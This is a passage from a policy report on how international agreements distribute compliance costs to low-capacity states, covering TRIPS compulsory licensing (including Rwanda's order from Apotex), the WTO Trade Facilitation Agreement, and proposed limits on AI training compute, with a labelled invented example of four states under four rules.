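The "rest of the world" row groups all low-income countries with much richer ones such as Australia and Saudi Arabia, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. As a group, these countries apparently protected inventors no more effectively in 2015 than in 1992. They gained a little from stronger patents in China and India, which encouraged innovation at other people's expense. But they would lose about 1 per cent of consumption if they enforced patents as strictly as the United States does. Weak enforcement, which a lawyer would count as non-compliance, seems to have spared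 many of them most of the cost.

### A licence for countries without factories

TRIPS lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows another firm to make a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for some payment. This is the main protection against very high drug prices. But the original agreement required licensed firms to produce mainly for the domestic market. Brazil could license a Brazilian factory, but Rwanda had none, and if the drug was patented in another country, a firm there could not legally make it mainly for Rwandans.

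At the height of the HIV epidemic, developing countries argued that public health should come before patents. In Doha in 2001, WTO ministers confirmed the right to issue compulsory licences and promised a solution for countries without drug factories. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, cite this campaign as a case of global south countries influencing international rules, and think such countries could also influence rules on advanced AI. The campaign changed the law, but a harder test of its influence is whether the new law delivered medicines.

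The solution began as a temporary waiver in August 2003 and became a permanent amendment in 2017. Under it, the importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much, and usually has to show that it cannot make the drug itself. The exporting country licenses a named firm to make that quantity for that destination, and reports the licence to the WTO. If the drug is also patented in the importing country, that country's government must normally issue a licence too. The firm has to put distinctive markings on the pills or packaging so that nobody can resell them unnoticed in a rich country.

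Houston and Beall found that more than 30 countries have passed laws to allow the export of medicines made under compulsory license, but that only one country had completed such an export (*Could the Paragraph 6 Compulsory License System be Revised to Increase Participation*, 2019).

### Rwanda's one order

The Canadian firm Apotex developed a pill that combined three HIV drugs and submitted it to Canada's health regulator in December 2005. The regulator approved it in June 2006, but no country asked for it for the next year. The rest of the chronology comes from Canada's statement to the WTO, in Knowledge Ecology International's *Canada's Intervention to TRIPS Council* (2010).

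In July 2007 Apotex wrote to three patent-owning companies to ask for voluntary licences, and Rwanda notified the WTO that it wanted 15.6 million tablets. The Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network calculates that this would treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex applied for a compulsory licence on 4 September and got it 15 days later. *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda* (Hestermeyer, 2007) notes that the licence covered nine patented inventions.

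Apotex had permission to make the tablets but still had no buyer. Rwanda opened a public tender in October, and Apotex announced in May 2008 that it had won. The first 6.8 million tablets left Canada in September 2008, and another 7.6 million followed a year later. The first shipment came almost three years after the submission to the regulator.

Canada concluded that its system worked well because licensing had taken just over two months and other steps caused the rest of the delay. That account of the delay is accurate, but patients get the medicine only if every step succeeds. To use the exception, a health ministry has to forecast its demand, find a foreign manufacturer, notify the WTO, run a tender and check the quality of what arrives. Rwanda had the simplest version of the procedure, because least-developed countries do not have to prove that they lack factories, and it could promise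 not to enforce any Rwandan patents.

The order was also too small to be attractive. Apotex charged roughly 20 US cents a tablet, so the 14.4 million tablets brought in just under $3 million. The company said it would not use the system again unless the government simplified it. Houston and Beall report speculation that the real reason was the price, which Apotex had cut to an unprofitable level to win the tender.

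A later attempt supports the second explanation. Teva Canada, another maker of generic drugs (cheaper copies of branded ones), lost a court case over patents on the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil. It then started the process of exporting the drug under the Canadian system but gave up. Houston and Beall suspect that Teva mainly wanted to be ready to sell in Canada once the patents expired. They point out that Canadian generics companies often pay for long patent lawsuits, so these companies will put up with complicated procedures when the market is large enough. Simpler forms would therefore only partly help a country like Rwanda, because its orders would still be small.

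Canada also argued in its defence that few countries used the system because they had better ways to buy drugs. Médecins Sans Frontières observed at the time that Rwanda already imported generic HIV drugs (IP-Watch, 2007). Until 2005 India granted no patents on medicines themselves, so Indian firms could copy new drugs and export them freely. International funds paid for much of the supply. Access to HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa grew rapidly while the export system was hardly used.

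So the lack of orders does not prove that the system left patients untreated. But the alternatives depended on Indian law and foreign donors, neither of which Rwanda controlled. The exception was meant for cases where such alternatives failed, and it was tested again in 2021. Bolivia notified the WTO that it needed Covid-19 vaccines, and a small Canadian firm, Biolyse, offered to make them. Canadian law allowed such exports only for products on an official list. The government did not add Covid-19 vaccines to the list, and Bolivia got no vaccines through the exception.

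### The Covid-19 decision

In October 2020, India and South Africa had proposed a much broader waiver that would suspend most TRIPS duties for any product needed against Covid-19, including duties to protect trade secrets. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed the proposal, and the United States supported a waiver for vaccines only.

In June 2022, WTO ministers agreed on a narrow version of the proposed TRIPS waiver. For five years, a developing country may let firms make patented Covid-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and export any share of them to other developing countries. The government can do this by emergency decree and tell the WTO afterwards. The decision does not cover tests and treatments, and in 2024 members gave up trying to add them.

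No government is known to have used the decision, which expires in June 2027. By the time ministers adopted it, manufacturers had more vaccine than they could sell. The decision also covered only patents, and a firm copying a vaccine usually needs manufacturing knowledge that the patent does not contain. A country without a vaccine factory still had to wait for another country to act.

### What poor countries were supposed to gain

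Defenders of TRIPS argue that patents fund research and that poor countries benefit from the results. Without patent protection, firms have less reason to develop a drug that others can copy immediately. TRIPS lists innovation and technology transfer among its objectives.

The argument about innovation is well supported for rich countries. Hémous and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kyle and McGahan, who compared research on diseases common in different regions as countries introduced drug patents. Stronger patents in developed countries led to more research on the diseases common there. The study found no significant effect for developing countries, probably because patients who cannot afford a drug are a poor market with or without a patent.

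Some models weaken the case for a single standard. In the model of Hémous and colleagues, world welfare is highest when the most innovative countries protect patents very strongly and most developing countries do not protect them at all. Every country gains from this arrangement compared with 2015, including those that pay for the protection. Scherer's *A Note on Global Welfare in Pharmaceutical Patenting* (2002) had already found that, under plausible assumptions, the world was better off if poor countries could copy drugs freely. Other models are more favourable to TRIPS. McCalman found in 2005 that it might benefit every country in the long run once innovation could respond.

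The evidence of technology transfer is better for middle-income countries. Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006) studied 16 countries that strengthened their patent laws and found that American companies then transferred more technology to their local subsidiaries, as measured by royalty payments. But these were countries such as Brazil, China and South Korea, which already had the factories and engineers to use it. TRIPS obliges rich governments to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries, but it sets no amount, and each government decides what to report as an incentive.

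The fear that patents would make medicines unaffordable has also proved only partly right. A 2016 study by Duggan and colleagues found that after India began to patent drugs in 2005, prices rose moderately for the drugs that received a patent. India had written strict rules on what could be patented, but many smaller countries lacked the lawyers and the bargaining power to do the same.

The strongest argument for accepting TRIPS was the rest of the Uruguay Round package, which included tariff cuts. Hémous and colleagues simulated a return to the old patent rules in the six developing countries together with the tariffs of 1992. Every country lost, including India, whose welfare fell by 3.3 per cent. This estimate calls for some caution because forecasts of the Round's benefits have differed enormously. CEPR's *The Relative Impact of Trade Liberalization on Developing Countries* contrasts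 an official American forecast of 100 to 200 billion dollars a year for the United States with an academic one of 12.9 billion. But the effects of tariffs and patents differ enough in size that the conclusion could hold even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

It shows that joining the WTO was probably worthwhile, but not that TRIPS itself was. India would have done better still with the lower tariffs and its old patent law, but rich countries were not willing to offer that, so a government deciding whether to join had to weigh the whole package against staying out. The package was least favourable for countries with few exports, which had less to gain from lower tariffs but paid much the same fixed administrative costs as their neighbours.

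## The Trade Facilitation Agreement and duties that wait for capacity

TRIPS set one deadline for each group of countries. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, a later WTO agreement on customs procedures, lets each developing country set its own deadlines and postpone obligations until it has received help to carry them out.

The agreement took effect on 22 February 2017. By early 2026, 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified it, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. Its twelve technical articles deal with everyday obstacles at borders. For example, governments must publish their customs rules and, if an importer asks, say how they will classify a product before it arrives. One of the most ambitious measures is the "single window", one place where traders submit the documents that customs, health and other agencies require.

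### Three categories that each country fills itself

Developed members had to apply every provision from the first day. According to the treaty text in the WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, every other member sorts the provisions into three categories:

- Category A provisions apply as soon as the agreement takes effect, or up to a year later in a least-developed country.
- Category B provisions apply from a later date that the country chooses.
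- Category C provisions also apply from a later date, but only once the country has received help to build the capacity it needs.

No other member has to approve the sorting. A government might put a commitment not to require customs brokers in category A, because that takes little more than a change in the law. It might put publishing average clearance times in category B, since its own officials could learn to measure them. A single window needs software and agreements between ministries, so it would probably go in category C. It was among the five measures for which countries most often needed help in 2025 and 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Members underscore continued focus on trade facilitation implementation and assistance*. NDSU (2025), a summary of research at North Dakota State University, puts the upfront cost of a single window at $4 million to $22 million.

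A country chooses freely, but it has to choose by certain dates. A least-developed country that ratified early had the following timetable.

| Deadline | What the country had to tell the other members |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Which provisions it had put in each category |
| February 2019 | What help it needed for category C |
| February 2020 | Final dates for category B |
| February 2021 | Its arrangements with donors, and provisional dates for category C |
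| August 2022 | How far the help had progressed, and final dates for category C |

The final dates become part of the treaty. A country that neither gives a date nor asks for more time must apply the provision within a year of the missed deadline, so it cannot postpone a duty just by staying silent.

### One country's schedule

The WTO (2026) publishes each member's schedule as percentages of the agreement's provisions. One least-developed country put 11.8 per cent in category A and 24.4 per cent in category B. Including the category C provisions whose dates have arrived, about 46 per cent have fallen due. The remaining 54 per cent, apparently all in category C, fall due between December 2026 and December 2035 if the country receives the help.

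If the last of these measures is a single window and the donor's project runs late, the country would tell the committee of members that oversees the agreement, at least 90 days before the deadline, when it now expects to finish and why. As a least-developed country, it would be entitled to up to three more years, until December 2038, without anyone's consent. Other developing countries are entitled to up to 18 months. A longer first extension, or any second one, needs the committee's approval. Under the treaty, the committee must consider such requests sympathetically.

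If the committee refuses and the country still thinks it lacks the capacity, it can declare itself unable to comply. The committee then has 60 days to appoint five independent experts, including at least one from a least-developed country. They examine the claim and make a recommendation within 120 days. This procedure applies only to category C. While it runs, no other member can bring a dispute over the provision. For a least-developed country, that protection ends when the committee decides or two years after it first discusses the recommendation, whichever comes first.

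Least-developed countries also have eight years after they apply a category B or C provision before anyone can bring a dispute about it. If the single window opened in December 2038, the first dispute over it could come in December 2046, almost 30 years after the agreement took effect. Least-developed countries' protection for category A provisions ended in February 2023. Other developing countries had two years' protection for category A and have none for categories B and C.

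Least-developed countries have chosen quite different schedules. According to WTO figures, a second country in this group had 58.8 per cent of the provisions in force, with the last due in December 2029. A third had 92.9 per cent in force, with the last due in July 2026.

The threat of a dispute is weak in any case, because the WTO still has no working appeal court. The Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) quotes a WTO official as saying that governments had made 25 appeals "into the void". Members can also raise complaints in the Trade Facilitation Committee. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) lists eight from the committee's October meeting. In one, Switzerland questioned the practices of a West African monetary union, most of whose members are least-developed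 countries. The others concerned Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Thailand, Italy and Romania.

### What the implementation rate counts

The WTO's *Implementation commitments by grouping (developed, developing and LDC Members)* (2026) puts the overall implementation rate at 89.6 per cent in September 2026. It lists 23 per cent for developed members, 49.8 for developing members and 15.6 for least-developed countries. These three figures add up to nearly the total, so they must be each group's contribution to it, not the rate within each group.

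An early count in tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing trade facilitation agreement* gives the rate within each group. Combined with the overall rate at the time, these rates imply that least-developed countries account for about 22 per cent of all commitments and developing members for about 55 per cent. Dividing each group's recent contribution by its share gives its approximate current rate.

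| Group | Early count | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed members | 100% | 100% |
| Developing members | 59.1% | About 90% |
| Least-developed countries | 21.6% | About 70% |
| All members | 60.4% | 89.6% |

The WTO compiles the rate entirely from governments' notifications. A measure counts once its notified date arrives, even if traders notice no change at the border. UNCTAD (2026), the UN's trade and development body, compared the notifications of 26 developing and least-developed countries with assessments made in those countries. The two differed for 89 per cent of the commitments, and in 77 per cent of cases the country had done less than it had notified.

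UNCTAD's data come from the Reform Tracker, a monitoring tool it provides and recommends, so UNCTAD has some interest in showing that notifications are unreliable. Countries that use the tool may differ from those that don't. But governments also tended to overrate themselves under the International Health Regulations. The rates are better evidence of what countries have promised than of how their customs offices work.

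### Help requested and help received

Donor countries agree to "facilitate" assistance on terms that both sides accept, and they must report each year what they have paid out. The treaty sets no amount, and no donor has to accept a particular request, so donors promise less than the three categories might suggest. On this point the treaty is hardly stronger than the International Health Regulations.

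Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, a poor state that cannot pay for a single window because donor money has not come can keep that duty on hold, provided it follows the procedures. The International Health Regulations were stricter, since a state that could not pay for a laboratory was in breach once its extensions ran out. The Agreement therefore shifts some of the risk that donors will not deliver from poor states to the traders and governments that wanted the reform.

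Many countries have needed this protection. In 2025, 196 category C measures fell due, the most for any year in a schedule that runs to 2050. By February 2026 governments had asked for 364 extensions, and Freight News reports that three-quarters of them concerned category C.

The WTO has a small office, the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility, that helps countries find donors. An article on eTrade for all, a UN-led online platform, reports that the facility has helped 46 countries seek assistance, 18 of them least-developed. Ten have found donors with its support, but only two of those were least-developed. Governments can also approach donors directly, so these numbers don't cover all the help countries have received, but they suggest that the poorest countries have had more trouble than others finding a donor through the facility.

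Countries also need staff to ask for help. Each member must have a national committee to coordinate the reforms, and UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) surveyed 47 of these committees. In 2025, 41 per cent of them did nothing to raise money, and eight did not meet, some because they could not afford to. Burundi, Madagascar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were among the countries that relied on UNCTAD projects, funded by Britain and the African Development Bank, even to write or review their plans.

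Since donors decide which requests to accept, a country's schedule can depend on their priorities as much as on its own. If a government most needs a better system for choosing which cargo to inspect, but the only willing donor prefers to fund a website, it will probably get the website first. The treaty responds to Finger's complaint that trade rules drew money away from more urgent needs, but it only requires donors to try to help least-developed countries without compromising existing development priorities.

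World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Discuss Aid for Trade, Technical Assistance, LDC Priorities* reports a forecast that trade-related aid to least-developed countries would fall by up to 26 per cent in 2025. At the October 2026 meeting, several groups of developing countries said they were worried about the future of the WTO facility. Under the agreement, a cut in aid delays the poorest countries' reforms and the resulting benefits, but does not put those countries in breach.

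### Lower trade costs than before, but not as low as forecast

The WTO predicted in 2015 that the agreement would cut trade costs by 9.6 to 23.1 per cent, according to The Jordan Times' *WTO sees up to $3.6 trillion boost to trade*. A March 2026 study by Duval and Utoktham for the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, which UNCTAD quotes, found a much smaller average reduction of 1.5 to 4 per cent. The gap may narrow as countries apply the remaining provisions, since the WTO assumed they would apply more of them than they have so far.

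Duval and Utoktham used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading between them. They estimated that without the agreement, world trade in farm and manufactured goods would have been more than 9 per cent lower, and real wages 1.4 per cent lower.

*Trade and welfare effects of the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Beverelli, Gourevich and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of model and found that the agreement had increased total trade by only 1.17 per cent and farm trade by 5 per cent. The gains came especially from farm trade between developing countries that had made commitments. The paper could cover only the agreement's first few years, which may partly explain its lower estimates. The WTO published this paper and a UN body published the more optimistic study, and both organisations promote customs reform.

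Steinbach and Zurita (2025) reached a less favourable result. They found that countries that had implemented more of the agreement took part less in international supply chains for food and farm products. Only three of the twelve articles had a positive effect, and even that might come from WTO membership. Steinbach and Zurita suggest that the cost of further measures may exceed their benefits. The single window had a negative effect in the short term, which NDSU attributes to its high upfront cost. A cost of at most 22 million dollars seems too small to explain much of a change in a country's farm trade, so other differences between countries may be involved.

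Countries chose their own schedules, which makes all these estimates less certain. A country with a competent customs service can commit early, and its trade might have grown faster anyway. A country in difficulty may commit early to please a donor. In either case, a comparison of early and late reformers partly measures how they already differed.

### Deferral and the incentive to finish

A country could try to avoid its difficult duties indefinitely by putting them all in category C. The treaty makes this harder, because a second extension needs the committee's approval and a claim of incapacity goes to experts. But it sets no final date by which every country must have complied, and a government could choose a distant deadline at the start. The least-developed country with dates up to 2035 didn't need permission to choose them. The agreement also has no test to distinguish a country that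 can't comply from one that doesn't want to, unless the country first asks for more time.

Governments have nevertheless kept adding to their commitments, and some have finished early. By June 2026, 23 members had applied about 160 measures ahead of schedule, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. A government has good reason to finish even if no one threatens it or complains, because its own traders benefit. If a single window costs $10 million and saves a country's importers and exporters $3 million a year, it pays for itself in less than four years, and each year of delay means losing those savings.

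A country's trade facilitation reforms can also benefit other countries, and a presentation of the research by Beverelli and colleagues lists this among the reasons for a multilateral agreement. Much of Uganda's trade passes through the Kenyan port of Mombasa, for example, so faster clearance there helps Ugandan firms too. Kenya would count only its own gain when deciding how much to spend, so it might spend too little. The agreement can correct this if donors pay for the part of a reform that benefits other countries.

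Flexible deadlines suit customs reform because the reforming country gains so much and a delay seldom does serious harm to others. A security rule may meet neither condition. An office that searches for undeclared AI chips would not save local firms money, and it would mostly protect people abroad. A poor government would therefore have little reason to hurry, while other countries could be in danger until it acted.

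## Whether limits on training compute would shift costs to low-capacity states

Whether a poor government needs extra time or help to comply with a compute rule depends on what the rule requires it to do. Some designs would require almost nothing of it, while others would require a new law and a new office. The table covers two sets of rules in force, three proposals, and the health and trade agreements.

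| Rule | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Who pays | Help for poor states | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers selling in the EU | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Developers and the EU budget | None | Fines, loss of the EU market | European Commission |
| US chip licences | Exporters and foreign data centres | The chip, its destination and its users | Exporters, data centres and buyers | None | Loss of chips, import restrictions | US Commerce Department |
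| Certification of regulators | Governments | Buying chips or exporting AI products | Each government | Borrowed monitors, with no agreed funding | Loss of chips and markets | An international board and the main chip sellers |
| US–China declarations | The two governments and their developers | A run above an agreed size | The two governments, developers and host data centres | None | Closer inspection, loss of market access | The United States and China |
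| Worldwide ban above 10^24 FLOP | Every party | Joining, and any cluster above 16 H100s | The United States and China for the inspectorate, each party for its own searches | Possible access to computing, but no fund | Loss of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | The United States and China |
| International Health Regulations | Every state | Membership | Each state | Collaboration "to the extent possible" | None in law, travel bans in practice | All members, one vote each |
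| TRIPS | Every WTO member | Membership, after a deadline | Governments and buyers of patented goods | More time, vague promises of assistance | Trade retaliation | WTO members, in one package |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement | Every WTO member | Dates each poor country sets itself | Governments and donors | Some duties wait until help arrives | Trade disputes, after a delay | WTO members, and each country for its own schedule |

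The cost to a poor state depends mostly on what triggers its duties. A country without large developers has no duties under a rule that applies only to training runs above a certain size, but it does under one that applies to every member state. The worldwide ban has a size limit so low that it works almost like a membership rule, because a government has to search before it can know that it has no cluster of 17 chips. None of the agreements or proposals specifies how much help richer countries must give.

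### Three views of who would pay

Supporters of high thresholds expect them to have little effect on poor countries. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising the threshold over time so that it always covers only a small number of frontier systems. Anyone training a smaller model would avoid the regulatory burden.

Many proposed treaties would set a lower threshold than the EU's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for numerical thresholds in eight proposals and found them in four. Two would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, one above 10^25, and the MIRI draft above 10^24.

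The two proposals with the highest thresholds for a ban would also regulate fast clusters, starting at 10^17 operations a second in one and 10^18 in the other, roughly the rated peak of 100 and 1,000 H100s. At the working speed assumed earlier, 100 H100s would take almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations, where both proposals start to regulate training. A university could therefore come under the hardware rule with a cluster far too small for any regulated training run, so the hardware limit can matter more to a poor country than the better-known limit on training.

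Other researchers argue that foreign rules reach poor countries anyway. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls this regulatory spillover. It describes governments that choose between American, European and Chinese approaches while depending on foreign technology and lacking money and strong institutions. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports critics' concern that European digital rules spread to countries without the capacity to enforce them. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies. A 2023 Kenyan bill would require licences for AI and robotics, but critics said it lacked effective means of enforcement.

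The Turkish broadcaster TRT World calls regulation "a capacity game" in a commentary. It argues that governments without technical staff pass laws they can't enforce and lose the power to audit systems that foreign companies train and host abroad.

Most of this evidence concerns AI law in general. A government that copied only the EU's compute threshold would spend very little, because no local developer would reach it. A treaty could impose costs more directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states that sign a limit to press others to sign too, because they would see the danger as a threat to all of humanity. A government that signed under this pressure would take on the treaty's duties even if it had no chips.

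Cost is also only one measure of fairness. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) proposes four tests: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity. A high threshold could pass the test on costs but fail the one on voice, because the countries it exempts may have had no say in setting it.

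Supporters of international rules reply that poor countries are also harmed when there are none. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, a Mail & Guardian opinion article by the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, points out that most African countries use frontier models but do not make them. They may still bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. He gives no estimate of this harm, and existing models, which a limit on new training would leave in use, can already cause much of it. His argument is more convincing for dangers that grow as models improve, such as automated cyberattacks.

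Even a small reduction in such a danger could justify the expense. Suppose compliance costs a country $2 million a year and a severe attack would cost it $2 billion, a tenth of its GDP. Compliance pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of an attack by at least 0.1 percentage points. But nearly all the protection would come from limits on American and Chinese developers, and the country would get that protection without joining. The argument therefore supports having a limit, but it supports duties for the poor country only if activity there could defeat the limit.

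### Four states under four rules

Cai and Guan warn against treating poorer countries as one group. India and Brazil can influence international rules, whereas many small island states depend on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. The four states in this example also differ greatly. All the figures are invented.

Suppose that a regulator costs 2 million dollars a year in any state that needs one.

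- The developer state has frontier companies and 100 sites to regulate, so its regulator costs 20,000 dollars a site.
- The host state has ten data centres with 10,000 H100s each, which foreign companies use. Its regulator costs 200,000 dollars a site.
- The university state has one cluster of 64 H100s, so its regulator costs 2 million dollars for one site.
- The renting state has no AI chips and spends a million dollars a year on computing power from abroad.

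Each state faces four possible rules. A high threshold covers only sites that could perform 10^26 operations in a year, which takes about 8,000 H100s. Certification requires every state that buys advanced chips to have an approved regulator. A low-threshold halt requires every state to register clusters above 16 H100s and search for hidden ones. A production limit caps the output of chip factories, which raises the price of a chip from $30,000 to $45,000 and the cost of renting one by 30 per cent. Owners replace their chips every five years.

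| | High threshold | Certification | Low-threshold halt | Production limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer state | $20,000 a site | $20,000 a site | $20,000 a site, and no new frontier models | Dearer chips, though its own firms may collect the difference |
| Host state | $200,000 a site | $200,000 a site | $200,000 a site, and lost training business | $300 million a year more for new chips |
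| University state | Nothing | $2 million a year | $2 million a year | $192,000 a year more for new chips |
| Renting state | Nothing | Nothing, unless its exports need a certificate | Up to $2 million a year, with no site to regulate | $300,000 a year more in rent |

The high threshold bears out its supporters, because the university's 64 chips would need about 124 years to perform 10^26 operations.

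Certification is not worth the cost for the university state, because the regulator would cost more every year than the 1.92 million dollars it took to buy the cluster. A sensible government would do without the certificate, and the university would have to rent computing power or keep its old chips. The administrative cost would then be zero, but the university would lose access to new chips, and a count of government spending would not include that loss.

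The halt is the only rule under which the renting state might need its own regulator even if it exported nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every party to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near forbidden subjects and penalises forbidden research, and a country without chips can still have such researchers. The renting state could probably manage with a smaller agency than the other states.

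Leaving the agreement would also be hard. Under the draft, a government would have to give 12 months' notice and remove its covered clusters from the country or disable them, so the university would lose its 64 chips. A country that never joined could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues mention banning this as a possible further step.

None of the four states needs a new office for a production limit unless it makes chips. The MIRI draft includes an optional version, in which the council could cap annual output at a level that let owners replace old chips and expand modestly. In the example, a production limit costs the university state about a tenth as much as certification does. But it raises costs for the renting state, which pays nothing under a high threshold. The host state's bill is by far the largest, although the companies that own its 100,000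 existing chips could also charge more for their use.

These results depend on the assumption that every regulator costs the same. If the university state needed only one official, at 100,000 dollars a year, its cost would fall to a twentieth of the original figure but would still be five times the developer state's cost per site. Skilled staff may be a tighter constraint than money. If a country has 50 engineers who could check a training run and the regulator hires ten of them, a fifth of the country's specialists will spend their time on one cluster.

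### When the weakest state matters

The International Health Regulations bind every state because an outbreak can begin anywhere. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes problems that one or a few capable states can solve for everyone from problems in which the weakest state can undo the work of all the others. One country can develop a vaccine that the whole world uses, but Barrett (2003) explains in *Global Disease Eradication* that a disease is gone only when every country has eliminated it. In his model, which combines epidemiology with game theory, countries can fail to eradicate a disease even when the worldwide benefits exceed the costs. He concludes that eradication generally requires strong international institutions.

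The number of chips needed to break a limit on training determines whether the limit could fail in many countries or only a few. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about a month. Few countries have that many, and the rest could not break the limit even if their governments did nothing to enforce it. A university with 64 of these chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months, so a limit at that level could fail in any of dozens of countries. Lower limits therefore resemble disease control more closely, because more countries could cause them to fail.

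An outbreak needs no imported equipment, but even with a low limit, a training run needs chips from a small number of factories, and exporters can record where they send them. Poor police and customs services can therefore make a country the weak point in a limit on training if it has imported many chips, but not if it has none. This supports duties that grow with the number of chips in a country, rather than equal duties for all.

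The small number of important countries is also an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models restraint as a problem between two countries, cites earlier research showing that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. *The Closing Window* warns that coordination would become harder if AI development spread to more countries.

Finished models are much more like an infectious disease, because if a catastrophically dangerous one were released, a single unwatched cluster could be enough to do the harm. According to *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett thinks it would be far less costly never to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Poor countries therefore have a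 reason to want strict limits on the largest developers now, before their own small clusters need inspecting.

### How falling compute needs would spread the duties

The number of countries that could break a limit grows as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP now will in five years take

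10^25 / 3^5 = 10^25 / 243 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

The university's 64 chips would need more than 12 years for the first amount but only 19 days for the second.

Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times more operations each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 a year, or about 900 in five years. At two dollars per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about 14 million dollars today. At these rates, training an equally capable model in five years would cost about 15,000 dollars, which many universities could afford.

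The effect on poor states depends on what the threshold is supposed to track. Belfield's threshold follows the frontier, so it rises and continues to cover only the few largest developers. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent models above a fixed level of danger, so its thresholds have to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that the smallest cluster governments need to monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers could train dangerous models, and they doubt that monitoring those computers would be feasible or desirable.

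A rising threshold is reasonable if the main danger comes from models more capable than society has prepared for, because defences can improve too. If a capability is dangerous whenever anyone has it, the threshold has to fall, and the duties reach more countries each year. If governments left the threshold unchanged, no new country would have duties, but the rule would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to cover.

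Estimates differ widely on how fast compute requirements are falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Another estimate takes the fall in the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a difficult science test, and removes the part due to better hardware. The result is 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

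| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^25 FLOP becomes in five years | Time on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 2.7-fold | 7 × 10^22 | About a month |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 19 days |
| 6.75-fold | 7 × 10^20 | 8 hours |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10^16 | Half a second |

The last row is hard to believe, so a 60-fold rate probably could not last five years. If it did, no limit on compute would work. The estimates of 1.54 and 6.75 come from the cost of running models, which is only indirect evidence about training. Unadjusted prices have fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but part of that drop comes from better chips, changes in pricing and extra training that makes models cheaper to run.

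*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how much capability improved at a fixed amount of training compute. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a median of about 0.4. Because the range is so wide, a treaty that lowered its compute threshold by a fixed percentage each year would probably soon be too strict or too loose.

The threefold rate of progress may not last if it depends on rare discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the replacement of an older network design, the LSTM, by the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

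The same paper finds that the gains are much smaller for small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. This provides only limited reassurance about university clusters, because 64 H100s perform 10^16 operations in less than a second and can carry out far larger runs.

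Restrictions on research, like those in the MIRI draft, could also slow progress. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI systems may take over much of this research relatively early, which would speed it up.

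Governments could instead slow the spread of chips. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. If a low-capacity state's university rented computing power this way, the state would have no cluster to inspect. It would save the cost of a regulator but depend permanently on a foreign supplier.

### Which rules would pay incumbents

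TRIPS raises what poor countries pay to foreign patent owners. A compute rule has a similar effect if it creates a shortage of something that a few foreign companies already control.

Reporting rules do not create payments of this kind, because a developer that reports a training run gets no right to stop others from training a similar model. The US–China declarations would not create them either.

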